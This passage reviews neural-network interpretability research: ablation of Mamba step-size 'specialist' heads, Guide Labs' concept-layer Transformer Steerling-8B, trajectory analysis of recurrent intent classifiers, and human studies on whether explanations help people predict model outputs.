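In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether the units that respond to something are also responsible for how the model handles it. They studied Mamba models, whose step size is unusually large at boundaries such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Each channel in Mamba-1 has its own step size, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and uses one step size per head. Jiang and Zhang used the term "specialists" for units that responded to the opening marker but to no other kind of boundary. They switched off the specialists and measured how much the model's prediction error rose just after the marker,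 compared with switching off the same number of random units.

In Mamba-1 the labels worked. Switching off the specialist channels of the smallest model raised the error by 3.76 nats more than switching off random ones, and a rise of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. In Mamba-2 they found three complications:

- A different set of heads, chosen by how strongly they were activated, had at least as large an effect. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads.
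- Heads that responded to the opening marker in much the same way as the specialists, but also to line breaks, did not have the same effect when switched off.
- Altering the step size, which was the basis for choosing the specialists, changed the error by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3.

Without the specialist heads, the model found a hidden fact in none of the 30 texts, down from all 30. But an analyst who stopped at the first set would have reported it as the mechanism, even though another set would have worked as well.

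This counts against analysing a network afterwards, since the answer depends on where the analysis starts. It doesn't favour simplified recurrences either, because Mamba-2 has one. Although its state is an exact sum within each layer, finding which heads mattered still took thousands of interventions. The third result resembles that of the video experiment with READ, where the output gates mattered far more than the coefficients of the recurrence.

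### Training a language model to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs have made the most ambitious recent attempt to design a traceable network. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, is a Transformer, so it tests the general claim behind the fifth premise but not the simplified recurrent unit.

They want a user to be able to ask which parts of the input mattered, which ideas were responsible for the output, and which training texts resemble it. They also set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

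- The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes those variables.
- The changes are of a kind the model met in training.
- The human-readable labels describe the variables accurately.
- The explained part covers a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported.

To meet these, they put a layer of labelled concepts between the Transformer and its final linear map. The score of each possible next token is then an exact sum of one contribution per concept, plus a remainder. They also trained the model to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word to test whether it mattered gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. This avoids the problem Arras and colleagues had with missing numbers.

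The sum over concepts has an advantage over the sum in a gated unit, because changing a concept changes the score by exactly the amount of its contribution. Only a fixed linear map follows the concept layer, so no gates respond to the change. This guarantee does not cover how the Transformer identified the concepts in the text, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, which would make its label incomplete even though its contribution was numerically correct.

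The main added work was preparing the data. The researchers found no suitable list of concepts, so they built one with more than 33,000 entries and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer takes up 4 per cent of the parameters. Comparisons of smaller models trained with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power, showed that it reduced performance slightly and that this reduction did not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder.

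Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of comparable open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This difference makes it hard to tell how much of the gap in scores is due to the concepts, so the smaller matched models are better evidence of the concepts' effect on performance.

### Questions, costs and checks

A traceable network is built with particular questions in mind. A simplified unit shows which inputs make up a state, and Steerling-8B shows which labelled concepts make up a score. Analysing an ordinary network after training can address questions that nobody planned for.

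*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studies ordinary recurrent networks that classify requests to an assistant, such as adding a song to a playlist. The researchers treated each sentence as a path through the space of hidden states. On a balanced dataset, the paths ended in distinct clusters, one for each kind of request. On an unbalanced dataset, the clusters for rare requests were degraded. The researchers could also distinguish two causes of error that scores for individual words would not have shown. Some states were poorly separated, while others were well separated but poorly matched to the final linear map.

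Networks can be designed to be more traceable than the gated units. Foerster and colleagues could work out the whole procedure their input-switched network used to count brackets, and with almost-linear networks it is possible to tell when a trace has failed. However, both designs give up more than the additive network does.

| | Simplified gated unit | Later analysis of an ordinary network | Steerling-8B |
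|---|---|---|---|
| What is exact | the sum that makes up a layer's state | the total, under many different splits | the sum of concept contributions to a score |
| What remains open | credit for the gates, and everything after the layer | which split, probe or set of units to trust | how the model detects concepts in the text |
| Main cost | training a new network | work on each new model and question | labelling the training data |
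| Check | change an input and rerun | change an input or a state and rerun | mask a token or edit a concept |

The last row has much the same entry in every column, so building a traceable network does not remove the need to test it. A direct test of the fifth premise would be to train an additive network and an LSTM on the same task, compute contributions in one and relevance scores in the other, and see which better predict the effect of removing a word. None of the papers that introduced the simplified units reports such a comparison. The closest result comes from Pitorro and Treviso's Mamba-2 model without its activation function, where an exact split did not improve word alignments.

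### Whether people understand the models better

Tests with people give little support to either side. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Those who could see the workings of a model with only two factors were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in.

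In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output on new cases. They tested several explanation methods, including one built into the model, on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, and people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

Neither study used recurrent networks. Madsen and colleagues ran a human study, but it examined whether the concepts in their library make sense to people, not whether people can predict what the model will do. Lee and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, presented their arrows between words for readers to judge by eye, and did not test whether the arrows helped anyone predict the network's next word.
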